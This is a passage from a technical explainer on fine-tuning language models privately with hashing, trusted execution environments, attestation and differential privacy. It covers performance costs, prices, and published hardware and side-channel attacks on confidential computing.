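The system isn't meant to hide what a query is about, because queries on different subjects have to lead to different documents. A topic classifier scored 0.89 out of 1 on raw embeddings, 0.88 on plain codes and 0.85 on codes with noise. Scores for identifying the writer fell further, from 0.39 to 0.17. The provider would probably still learn that the pharmacist was asking about psychiatric medicine.

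In the search tests, codes with this much noise gave results 99.4 per cent as good as those of a full search when the provider scored 2,000 documents. The privacy protection added 0.375 seconds to an answer that otherwise took about 5.75 seconds.

These results don't carry over to training, because the search depends on encrypted scoring to correct errors in the codes. When the researchers searched for who made the poppies at the Tower of London, the closest codes belonged to passages about 10 Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage with the answer ranked 1,439th, and encrypted scoring moved it up to fifth. A provider that trained on the codes alone would have no such correction, so its model could learn to match the question about the poppies with passages about the Eiffel Tower.

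## How does a trusted execution environment keep the operator out of a training job?

Masking, noise and hashing limit what the provider learns by giving the model less to learn from. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the provider's machine trains on the pharmacist's full query, but in an area whose memory the hardware hides from the provider's staff and software.

### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

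The pharmacist's employer can encrypt its fine-tuning file before sending it, and the provider can keep it encrypted on disk. But a processor can't compute a gradient from encrypted words, so an ordinary machine first decrypts the file into memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call the data at this stage "data in use" and point out that, unlike stored and transmitted data, it remained at risk until recently.

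On a cloud machine, that memory is open to the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can therefore read the queries during training. Someone in the data centre could also read them by attaching a probe to the wires between the chips.

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the decryption step, but its overhead is high. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) put it at up to 10,000 times and consider the method impractical even for getting answers from a language model, which takes far less computation than training.

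### Early enclaves and their memory limits

Researchers first tried to train models privately with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which seals off part of a single program in an area called an enclave. Fast enclave memory was scarce, so the processor had to encrypt any data that didn't fit before moving it to ordinary memory, then decrypt and check it when bringing it back. Chiron, a training system from 2018, ran inside such enclaves. According to *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021), it couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs) or train large networks.

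Hashemi and colleagues built a system called DarKnight that passes the heaviest arithmetic to ordinary GPUs and hides the data from them with random numbers. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying an input x by a matrix of weights W. In a simplified version of the scheme, the enclave draws random noise r, sends x + r to one GPU and sends x − r to another. It then combines their answers:

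½ [W(x + r) + W(x − r)] = Wx

The enclave gets the exact result without either GPU receiving x. DarKnight mixes several inputs together using secret coefficients and does the remaining steps inside the enclave. It trained one image-recognition network more than eight times as fast as SGX alone, and two others 2.2 and 4.2 times as fast. But the enclave typically had room to encode only four to eight images at a time. The privacy guarantee also assumes that some of the GPUs don't pool what they receive, which is hard to rely on when one provider owns them all.

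### Sealing a whole virtual machine and its GPUs

Newer server processors can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Standard training software can run inside the virtual machine on ordinary Linux, which was difficult with SGX. But as Chrapek and colleagues note, the client has to trust the whole operating system inside the virtual machine instead of a small enclave.

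NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200 and B300. A GPU in this mode serves one confidential virtual machine and blocks all other access to its memory.

| Where the data is | Ordinary cloud machine | Confidential machine |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Readable by the hypervisor | Encrypted by the processor |
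| Link between processor and GPU | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Open to the host | Unencrypted, but closed to the host |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted on Blackwell, unencrypted on Hopper |

The GPU's memory can stay unencrypted because it sits inside the same sealed package as the GPU, where a probe can't easily reach it.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the processor encrypts each batch of data for the GPU and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the batch from there and decrypts it. The provider can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data. The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect tampering. It also uses a counter, so the same batch looks different each time it crosses the link, and the receiver rejects resent messages.

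### Launch and measurement

Suppose the employer wants to fine-tune an open model on its staff's queries. It encrypts the queries, keeps the key, and uploads the encrypted file. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine from a disk image containing the training program.

While the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the first piece of firmware by hashing it before it runs, the firmware hashes the operating system, and the operating system can hash the training program. If the provider substituted a program that also saved a copy of every query, the hashes would change.

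The GPU itself checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware before running it. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then sets up a secret key with the GPU using a Diffie–Hellman exchange. This lets both sides derive the same key and keep it secret even if someone records every message between them.

### Attestation

So far, the provider's machine holds only an encrypted file, and the employer doesn't know what software is waiting to open it. Attestation supplies the evidence in the form of signed reports from the hardware. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the process for an Intel processor and a Hopper GPU:

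1. The virtual machine asks the processor for a report containing its measurements. An Intel enclave on the same computer signs the report.
2. A verifier checks that the signature traces back to Intel and that the measurements match the software the client expects.
3. The verifier sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. A report saved from an earlier session would contain the wrong number.
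4. The verifier traces the GPU's signature to an identity key that NVIDIA built into the chip, and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of the certificates involved.
5. It compares the GPU's firmware and driver with NVIDIA's reference values.

The client can build the disk image itself to get the expected software measurements. With Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts confidential machines, the client checks the measurements against a public log.

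If a cloud provider ran the verifier, it could vouch for its own machines. Google Cloud therefore lets clients of Confidential Space, its service for pooling sensitive data, use a verifier run by Intel (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*).

Attestation shows which software is running. This is useful only if someone has checked that the software is harmless and nobody can break the hardware. A training job needs attestation only at the start, and in *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré found that attesting a processor and an H100 GPU together took two to six seconds.

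### Releasing the key

Once both reports pass, the client sends the key that decrypts its file. Only the machine that passed the checks should receive this key, so the virtual machine can create its own key pair at launch and include a fingerprint of the public key in its signed report. The client encrypts the file's key with that public key, so that only the virtual machine can decrypt it.

A client that trains often can leave this to a key service, which runs in its own TEE and releases keys according to the client's rules. Schambach and colleagues use such a service in ENCLAVEX, partly to protect against Kubernetes administrators. Many clouds manage their machines with Kubernetes, and its administrators can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and inspect its contents. ENCLAVEX therefore gives the key only to a training program whose hash is on the client's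 list. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory.

### Training, export and deletion

The training program decrypts the file, divides it into batches and passes them to the GPUs through the bounce buffer. The GPUs work on the full text, so they compute the same gradients and weight updates as on an unprotected machine.

When training ends, the program encrypts the new weights or adapter with a key the client controls before writing them to the provider's storage. Otherwise, the provider could prompt the finished model to learn about the queries used to train it. The client can also leave the model in a confidential machine and use it there.

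The same procedure can protect the base model. Its owner encrypts the weights and releases the key after checking the same reports as the client. Neither side then sees the other's secret. This would help a client that can't train locally because the provider won't share its weights. Both sides must agree on the training program. Phala's *Private Training*, a commercial service, supports joint approval by several data owners and produces a signed record of the code, datasets and model used.

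Deletion is more certain in a trusted execution environment than on an ordinary machine. The memory encryption keys exist only inside the chips, and the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. If the client also discards the key to its uploaded file, any copy the provider kept becomes unreadable. Differential privacy is still needed to limit what the finished model can repeat to its users.

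### What confidential training costs in speed

A TEE changes neither the training data nor the learning algorithm, so the model should be as accurate as one trained without protection. Small rounding differences can occur, as with any change of software or hardware. Training is slower, however, and the client has more engineering work to do.

The most carefully controlled measurements of training come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They used one computer with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs. They ran every job twice, with and without protection, on the same disks and GPUs, and restarted the computer between runs. An early test without these precautions had shown a 16 per cent drop in performance for a job where the real drop was 2 per cent.

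| Model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised parts. The number of bits indicates the precision of the arithmetic.

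Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, because calculations within each GPU ran at normal speed. Yin and Wang (2026), who work for Phala, likewise found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its usual speed.

Training needs a lot of this traffic. The dense model was too large to train on one GPU, so the researchers split every layer across all eight. Each GPU calculated part of a layer's result, and the GPUs had to add these parts together, an operation called an all-reduce, before the next layer could start. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption slowed this operation by 16 per cent, from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, and raised the typical delay for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The mixture-of-experts model does not split layers this way, but its GPUs constantly send tokens to one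 another's experts.

The 8-bit result is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid argue that lower precision shortens the calculations but not the messages, so encryption affects a larger share of each step. But in their runs, 8-bit training was slightly slower than 16-bit training even without protection, so the steps weren't shorter. With protection, 16-bit training was also faster on this machine.

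### Why LoRA loses more

Most clients would train a small LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. Asad and Grunseid didn't test that, but Verma and Drean (2026) did in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, so they also have a commercial interest, but they report larger slowdowns. The table converts their throughput losses to extra training time for comparison with the figures above.

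| Hardware | Model | Extra time, all weights | Extra time, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 27% | 42% |
| Eight H200s | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 22% | 48% |

LoRA reduces the calculations in each training step, but the processor still must send the GPU many commands, and each crosses the encrypted link. On the B300 machine, issuing one command took 26 microseconds with protection and 7.4 without. A step with 1,000 commands would take up to 19 milliseconds longer, which matters more if the step is short. Software can reduce this delay by recording a fixed sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single instruction.

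Verma and Drean's results also suggest that encryption may not be the main cause of delay between GPUs. The H200s are Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt the links between them, yet confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange, almost as much as the 10 to 15 it added on the B300s. Verma and Drean suspect the GPU's firmware does some fixed preparation before every exchange.

Blackwell has the further disadvantage that its GPUs have to do the additions in an all-reduce themselves in confidential mode. On an unprotected machine, the switch that connects the GPUs can do them, but the switch is outside the trusted hardware, so in confidential mode it can't read the numbers passing through it.

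In an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found far larger slowdowns. They gave each of four GPUs a full copy of a model and had them share their gradients after processing different examples. Training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, because the GPUs had to encrypt and check each of the many small messages they exchanged. Combining these into larger messages cut the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times. These figures probably overstate the slowdown today. Verma and Drean note that the only earlier paper they knew of on several Hopper GPUs, apparently this one, used emulated drivers.

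### Independent measurements on H100 GPUs

Researchers without a confidential computing product to sell have mostly measured inference, in which a finished model answers queries, on a single H100.

Chrapek and colleagues found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 4 to 8 per cent, with smaller losses for longer inputs and larger batches. Biderman and colleagues measured an average loss of 22 per cent for a model with three billion weights but only 0.3 per cent for one with 32 billion. The larger model spends more time calculating, so the fixed time added by encrypting each command is a smaller share of the total.

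Size didn't help in tests by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work for Mozilla Anonym and rented an H100 from Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15 per cent for a model with seven billion weights and by 17 per cent for one with 30 billion. (They report 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference by the slower speed.)

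These figures are broadly compatible with those in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, where confidential mode reduced throughput by 1 to 8 per cent on Blackwell with tuned software. Asad and Grunseid found that throughput could fall by 30 to 40 per cent with unmodified software, compared with 1 to 3 per cent on the same hardware when properly configured.

The H100 results come from a single GPU, so they don't include traffic between GPUs and can't confirm the training figures. They are still relevant to a client that wants to keep using its model in a confidential machine after training.

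### Training across several machines

Developers train the largest models across many machines. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this because the network card is outside the trusted hardware. The data must instead go from the GPU to its own machine's processor, over the network to the other machine's processor, and then to the other GPU.

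The slowest part is the encrypted link between processor and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second, because only one processor core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU. They didn't test training across machines, so the times that follow are rough estimates. A model with 70 billion weights has 140 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. Moving them over eight such links at once would take nearly two seconds in each direction, at every training step. A LoRA adapter with 100 million weights has only 0.2 gigabytes of gradients, and moving them would take a few hundredths of a second even over one link.

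Some cloud services don't allow it at all. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out clusters of confidential GPU machines.

For most clients, the practical limit is therefore what fits in one machine. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total. Training every weight commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 1,120 gigabytes and just fits, while one with 400 billion would need 6,400 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen weights take only two bytes each, so the larger model would fit in 800 gigabytes plus some working space.

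*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls training large models inside one machine's TEE impractical. It proposes running the job on ordinary GPUs, recording hashes of the intermediate results, and later repeating selected calculations in a processor's TEE to check them. This can show whether the provider did the training it promised, but it doesn't keep the queries secret, because the ordinary GPUs process them without protection.

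A new standard called TDISP should remove part of the bottleneck. It lets a GPU or network card join the confidential virtual machine as a trusted device and exchange data with it directly, without a bounce buffer. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the encryption TDISP relies on, and the software on Asad and Grunseid's machine didn't yet support it.

### Tuning without profiling tools

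Engineers normally speed up training with profiling tools, which show how long each GPU operation takes. Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters and detailed tracing, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is processing. It also makes one common timing function so unreliable that it can return negative durations. Some software uses that function to choose the fastest version of a calculation, so it may choose a slow one without anyone noticing.

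NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps the encryption on but unlocks the counters. A client could use it to tune the training program on invented queries, then switch to full protection for the real ones. During the real run, engineers can still measure overall speed and activity on the processor.

Programmers usually reserve a fixed block of main memory to speed up transfers to the GPU, but this method can also be slower than the ordinary one in confidential mode. On Verma and Drean's B300 machine, its speed fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11 in confidential mode, while the ordinary method reached 15.

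### Where clients can buy it

Several companies now rent out confidential GPUs for fine-tuning. These are their advertised prices in US dollars:

| Service | GPU | Price per GPU per hour | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | H100 | $3.08 | 24-hour minimum, or $2.38 reserved |
| Phala | H200 | $5.50 | $4.40 reserved |
| Verda | RTX PRO 6000 | $2.78 | Single GPU |
| Verda | B200 | $9.32 | Machines with eight GPUs |
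| Verda | B300 | $11.92 | Machines with eight GPUs |

The prices come from Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace* and Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads*. Verda charges half as much for spot capacity, which a cloud company can usually take back at short notice. Phala also offers ready-made LoRA training on encrypted datasets. Workshop Labs is building a private service on Tinfoil's machines to fine-tune open models on customers' data.

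Google offers two kinds of confidential GPU machine, according to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. One has H100s and an Intel processor with TDX. The other has RTX PRO 6000s and uses AMD's SEV, and was still in preview when Google announced it for inference and fine-tuning in June 2026. NVIDIA instead recommends SEV-SNP, which also protects memory against tampering. Google's managed container service adds a confidential computing charge to the normal price, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*. Microsoft's Azure also rents confidential H100s. Biderman and colleagues used them but still had to trust Microsoft, because the virtual machine ran closed-source code.

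At Verda's prices, eight B200s cost about $75 an hour. A job that takes ten hours without protection would cost $746, and the 13 per cent slowdown would add 1.3 hours and about $97. The 42 per cent slowdown that Verma and Drean measured for LoRA on B300s would add about $313. The pharmacist's employer, with a few thousand short queries, could probably train an adapter for a small open model on a single H100 within Phala's 24-hour minimum, which costs about $74.

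## What must a user still trust when training runs in a trusted execution environment?

An employer that fine-tunes a model in a trusted execution environment no longer has to trust the cloud provider's administrators with its staff's queries. It must still trust the chip makers, the software running inside the environment, and whoever controls the data centre.

| What the client trusts | What could go wrong | What the client can check |
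|---|---|---|
| The signing keys of Intel or AMD, and of NVIDIA | Someone with a stolen key could vouch for an unprotected machine | Whether the maker has revoked the key |
| The chips' firmware | A flaw could let the hypervisor into the virtual machine | The firmware version in the attestation report |
| The training program and the operating system around it | They could copy queries out of the machine | The source code, if the developer publishes it |
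| The verifier that checks the attestation | It could approve a machine that should fail | Everything, if the client runs the verifier itself |
| Whoever has physical control of the machine | They could attach equipment to its memory | Very little |

### What a valid attestation report leaves open

Attestation gives the client the hash of the training program, but the hash doesn't show what the program does with the data. Many training programs print a few examples to a log so that engineers can follow their progress. If that log goes to the provider's monitoring system, the pharmacist's query leaves the protected machine as readable text, and the attestation report is still correct. A program could also download more code after it starts, which a measurement at launch doesn't cover. Someone the client trusts therefore has to read the program and check that nothing leaves the machine except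 the encrypted model. (The model can still repeat queries to its users.)

The client also needs to be sure that its decryption key goes to the machine it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that adds attestation to an encrypted connection. The protocol checks that the software is genuine but not where the server is. An attacker can divert the connection so the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems.

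### Physical attacks on the memory

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. All four require brief physical access to the server and control of its ordinary software, and a provider has both.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, and the ability to corrupt it |
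| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and other secret keys from protected programs |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | On TDX, access to protected memory and forged measurements |

Current cloud servers use DDR5, the newer kind of memory. The Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, one of the universities behind the attack. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000.

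The attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server chips. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers could encrypt only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version supports a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel gave up some protections. Encrypting the same data at the same place in memory now always produces the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't detect whether the data it reads is current or an old version. Intel has indicated that an update can't change this on existing processors.

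The stolen attestation keys matter most to a training client, because the client releases its decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign reports for any computer, including one with no protection.

The researchers tested this on dstack, software from Phala, by combining a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. A notebook for running code and a chat interface for a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected. They didn't need to break into a GPU, because nothing tied the GPU's report to the machine that presented it. If a provider did the same with a training job, the employer would see valid reports from both chips and send an ordinary machine the key to its queries.

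*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a stolen key. The researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the hardware signed a valid report for it. They also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory as readable text and restored its original state, so it showed no sign of tampering. They demonstrated this second attack only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A stronger optional mode protects a customer's memory from it but doesn't stop the forged measurement.

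### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings of the 2025 attacks, but both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel says TEE.fail doesn't change that position (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD gave it as the reason for planning no mitigations against Battering RAM (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

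AMD has sometimes fixed flaws that its threat model excludes. In December 2025 it began releasing fixes for a flaw that let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places this flaw outside the threat model too, but AMD could correct it with new firmware. Both companies had also released software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 memory attack that needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, but Battering RAM works despite those fixes.

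It is reasonable to exclude physical attacks if the data's owner also owns the building or trusts the company that does. But a training service's client wants protection from a provider that may own the building, employ the technicians and control the hypervisor. Some designers have also assumed more protection than the chip makers promise. For example, ENCLAVEX, the key-release system by Schambach and colleagues, runs on Intel's TDX, but its threat model includes an attacker who probes the memory.

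De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who might gain physical access to a server: a rogue technician, someone who tampers with it during delivery, or police acting under a legal order. Encryption therefore offers less protection against court orders, because an authority could in principle require the provider to give access to the hardware while the job is running.

After TEE.fail, some operators began checking where their machines are. Chuang and colleagues describe checks that a machine is in a known cloud company's data centre, and stricter ones that accept only particular processors in places known to be secure. These checks make sense for blockchain networks, where a stranger can join with a computer at home. They don't protect a client from the company that runs the data centre. If a training company rents its machines from a larger cloud company, the client can use such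 a check to rule out tampering by the training company, but must then trust the cloud company.

### Attacks without physical access

Several attacks on AMD processors need only the control that a cloud administrator already has. These fall within what SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent.

One of them, Fabricked, interferes with how AMD's processors route data to memory while the server starts. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives a malicious host full access to the memory of a protected virtual machine, lets it forge attestation reports, and works every time. *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack on the same routing system with similar results. It leaves critical memory protections switched off even though the processor's startup checks still pass. A third attack, *SKYFALL*, recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.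 AMD has assigned it a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-40671.

Flaws like these are worse than the interposer attacks in one respect, because a single administrator could exploit them on many servers without entering the building. But manufacturers can often fix them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* reports a fix for a bug that let the hypervisor corrupt a running virtual machine by changing an undocumented setting. A client should therefore reject machines with outdated firmware and keep track of new flaws for as long as it uses the service.

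### What timing, addresses and message sizes reveal

Encryption hides the contents of data, but not when the data moves, where it is stored or how much of it there is. Leaks through such clues are called side channels. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that processors send memory addresses unencrypted, so someone with physical access can see which parts of the memory a program uses, even without reading the contents.

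Newer tools collect similar clues with software. TDXRay traces the memory use of Intel's confidential virtual machines in detail, according to AMD's notice *TDXRay*. SNPeek does comparable work on AMD's hardware and uses machine learning to estimate how much a program leaks, according to AMD's *SNPeek*. AMD calls the techniques in both studies known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write constant-time code, which takes the same steps and uses the same memory whatever the secret data is. AMD also points to features of its Zen 5 processors, including one that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. That feature doesn't stop an interposer, and Chuang and colleagues extracted secret keys from a Zen 5 machine that had it.

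Preparing the text is probably more exposed than training on it. The program first splits each query into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table. If "lithium" and "ibuprofen" are in different parts of the table, the pattern of lookups could reveal which word the query contains. Most of the later calculations multiply matrices in the same order whatever the words are. A client could avoid this exposure by splitting its queries into tokens before encrypting and uploading them.

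The GPU is harder to observe, because interposers can't reach its sealed memory and its performance counters are off. But the provider can still see the size and timing of the encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU. These could reveal the number of training steps and, unless the program disguises them, the lengths of the queries. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text also affects how much data each GPU sends to the others.

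The studies above examined CPUs, so they don't show how much someone could learn from these GPU signals. Knowing that a query has 30 tokens wouldn't reveal that it is about lithium, but it might help a provider that already had a copy of the query check whether it was in the file. The client can hide the lengths by padding every example to the same size, but this can add a lot of computation. If the average query has 40 tokens and the longest has 512, padding them all to 512 makes the model process nearly 13 times as many tokens. Padding each example to one of a few standard lengths requires less computation but leaks a little more.

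### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers requests that are too difficult for the model on a user's iPhone or Mac, such as summarising a long text, but doesn't train on them. Apple claims that PCC never stores user data, uses it only to answer the request, and lets outsiders verify both promises.

Apple publishes the compiled software that its servers run, records it in a public log, and lets researchers run it on their own machines. The user's device checks a server's attestation before sending a request. A separate company relays the request so that Apple doesn't see the device's IP address. The device also sends tokens to show that it is allowed to use the service. Apple issues these with blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it, so the token doesn't identify the user.

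In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) analysed the software on Apple's devices and built a tool for sending their own requests to the servers. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple describes. They also found that answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is only weak evidence that Apple deletes the data, because a server that saved every request but never used the copies would give the same answers.

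Researchers can't fully check Apple's software, because Apple has published only part of the source code and its builds aren't reproducible. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code and check that the hash of the result matches the hash of the file the company runs. Without one, researchers have to work out what the software does from the compiled program, which is slow and can miss things.

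The tests also found differences between Apple's descriptions and its servers' behaviour:

- Tokens that should have worked once worked between two and five times.
- The servers accepted a longer-lived token with an invalid signature, although Apple's published source code includes a check for this.
- An extra value stored with the one-time tokens makes it possible to tell which requests came from the same device. Apple sends everything needed for this only to the server that handles the request.

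None of these flaws exposed the text of a request. The missing signature check still matters to anyone who relies on published code, because the servers didn't behave as the public code described. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

A training service could publish its software in the same way, preferably with reproducible builds, but its promises would be harder to check than Apple's. PCC can delete a request as soon as it has answered it, whereas a training program has to keep the queries until the job ends and then export a model computed from them.

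### How much protection is left?

The case for TEEs is that they make it harder to snoop on user queries than ordinary services do. On an ordinary machine, an employee with access to the stored queries could search all of them for "lithium" in a few seconds. On a well-maintained confidential machine, the same employee would need control of the server's software, time alone with the hardware and some technical skill, all while the job was running. Most curious employees wouldn't try, and a thief who copied the provider's disks would get only encrypted files. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

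The cost of equipment is no longer much of an obstacle. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack, which they carried out for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the designs and firmware for their $159 device. TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The remaining obstacles are access to the server and the risk of getting caught, and both are smaller for a provider attacking its own machines.

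The strongest objection to TEEs is that many users can depend on one secret. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep transactions confidential. Every machine that verifies its transactions holds the same master key in its enclave, so breaking into one machine was enough to expose the whole network's confidential data. A training provider's key service could fail in the same way if it held many clients' keys in one TEE. An attacker couldn't use a stolen attestation key to decrypt files from earlier jobs, but could deceive every client that accepts the key until Intel learns of the theft and revokes it.

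A client can reduce this shared risk by keeping its own decryption key, releasing it separately for each job, and accepting reports only from particular processors. A key stolen from another machine would then be useless against that client. The client would still be exposed if the provider tampered with the machine running its job.

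## Which protections work together, and what does each combination cost?

Clients can combine methods so that one protects what another leaves exposed. Differential privacy has two rows in this table because its protection depends on who adds the noise.

| Method | What the provider still sees | What the finished model can leak | Whom the client must trust | How failure shows | Where the cost falls |
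|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Missed names, and the rest of the story | Whatever stayed in the text | Its own detection software | Checkers can spot a missed name, but nobody may notice a re-identification | Staff time for checking, and accuracy on tasks that need the details |
| DP-SGD run by the provider | Every query | Little about any one record, if ε is small | The provider, which holds the text and adds the noise | Rarely, since a model with too little noise simply works better | Accuracy (VaultGemma matched models about five years older) |
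| Noise added on the device | Altered text or embeddings, often recoverable at usable settings | Little beyond what the provider received | Its own software | Garbled text is obvious, but weak noise isn't | Accuracy, often severely |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | Codes that reveal topics and sometimes words | Who was in the data, unless the client adds noise | Anyone who knows a secret hash function | Silently, when someone guesses texts and compares codes | The model can sort texts but not write them |
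| TEE | Encrypted data, sizes and timings | Anything the model memorised | Chip makers, the program's developers and whoever controls the building | The wrong software fails attestation, but a physical attack can leave a valid report | Speed (11 to 48 per cent more time in recent tests) and engineering |

Combining two protections doesn't automatically give stronger protection. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, explain that each guarantee covers a particular change in the data and a particular observer. If the pharmacist's employer masks names and the provider then runs DP-SGD, the provider still sees the job, the town and the drug, because DP-SGD's noise protects against people who see only the finished model.

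### DP-SGD inside a TEE

When DP-SGD runs inside an attested TEE, the hardware hides the queries from the operator and the noise limits what the released model reveals. Attestation also lets the client check that the training program adds the noise, instead of relying on the provider's claim.

The operator can still switch the machine off. If the operator could restart a run from an earlier point, they might collect several noisy versions of the same update and average them to remove the noise. The system therefore has to keep a record of what it has released, stored where the operator can't reset it.

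Masking names first would help further, because DP gives weak protection to a name that appears in many records. If 50 queries mention Kari Nilsen and training gives each query ε = 2, the simple bound for her name is 50 × 2, or ε = 100. Software that catches 95 per cent of the mentions would leave two or three, lowering the bound to 4 or 6.

Nobody appears to have measured the combined overhead of DP-SGD and confidential GPUs. Adding the separate figures would be misleading, because each method changes the other's overhead. DP-SGD uses large batches, so the GPUs may spend more of their time calculating and less on encrypted messages. But software often splits large batches into small pieces to save memory, which requires more commands, and confidential mode slows every command.

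The closest measurement is in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), in which Ge, Qu and colleagues ran DP-SGD entirely inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, without a GPU. For small language models, this took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as DP-SGD on an ordinary GPU. They extrapolated these figures from only five steps, and much of the slowdown presumably came from the lack of a GPU. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 92.4 per cent without DP, 72.2 per cent at ε = 8 and 53.5 per cent at ε = 2.

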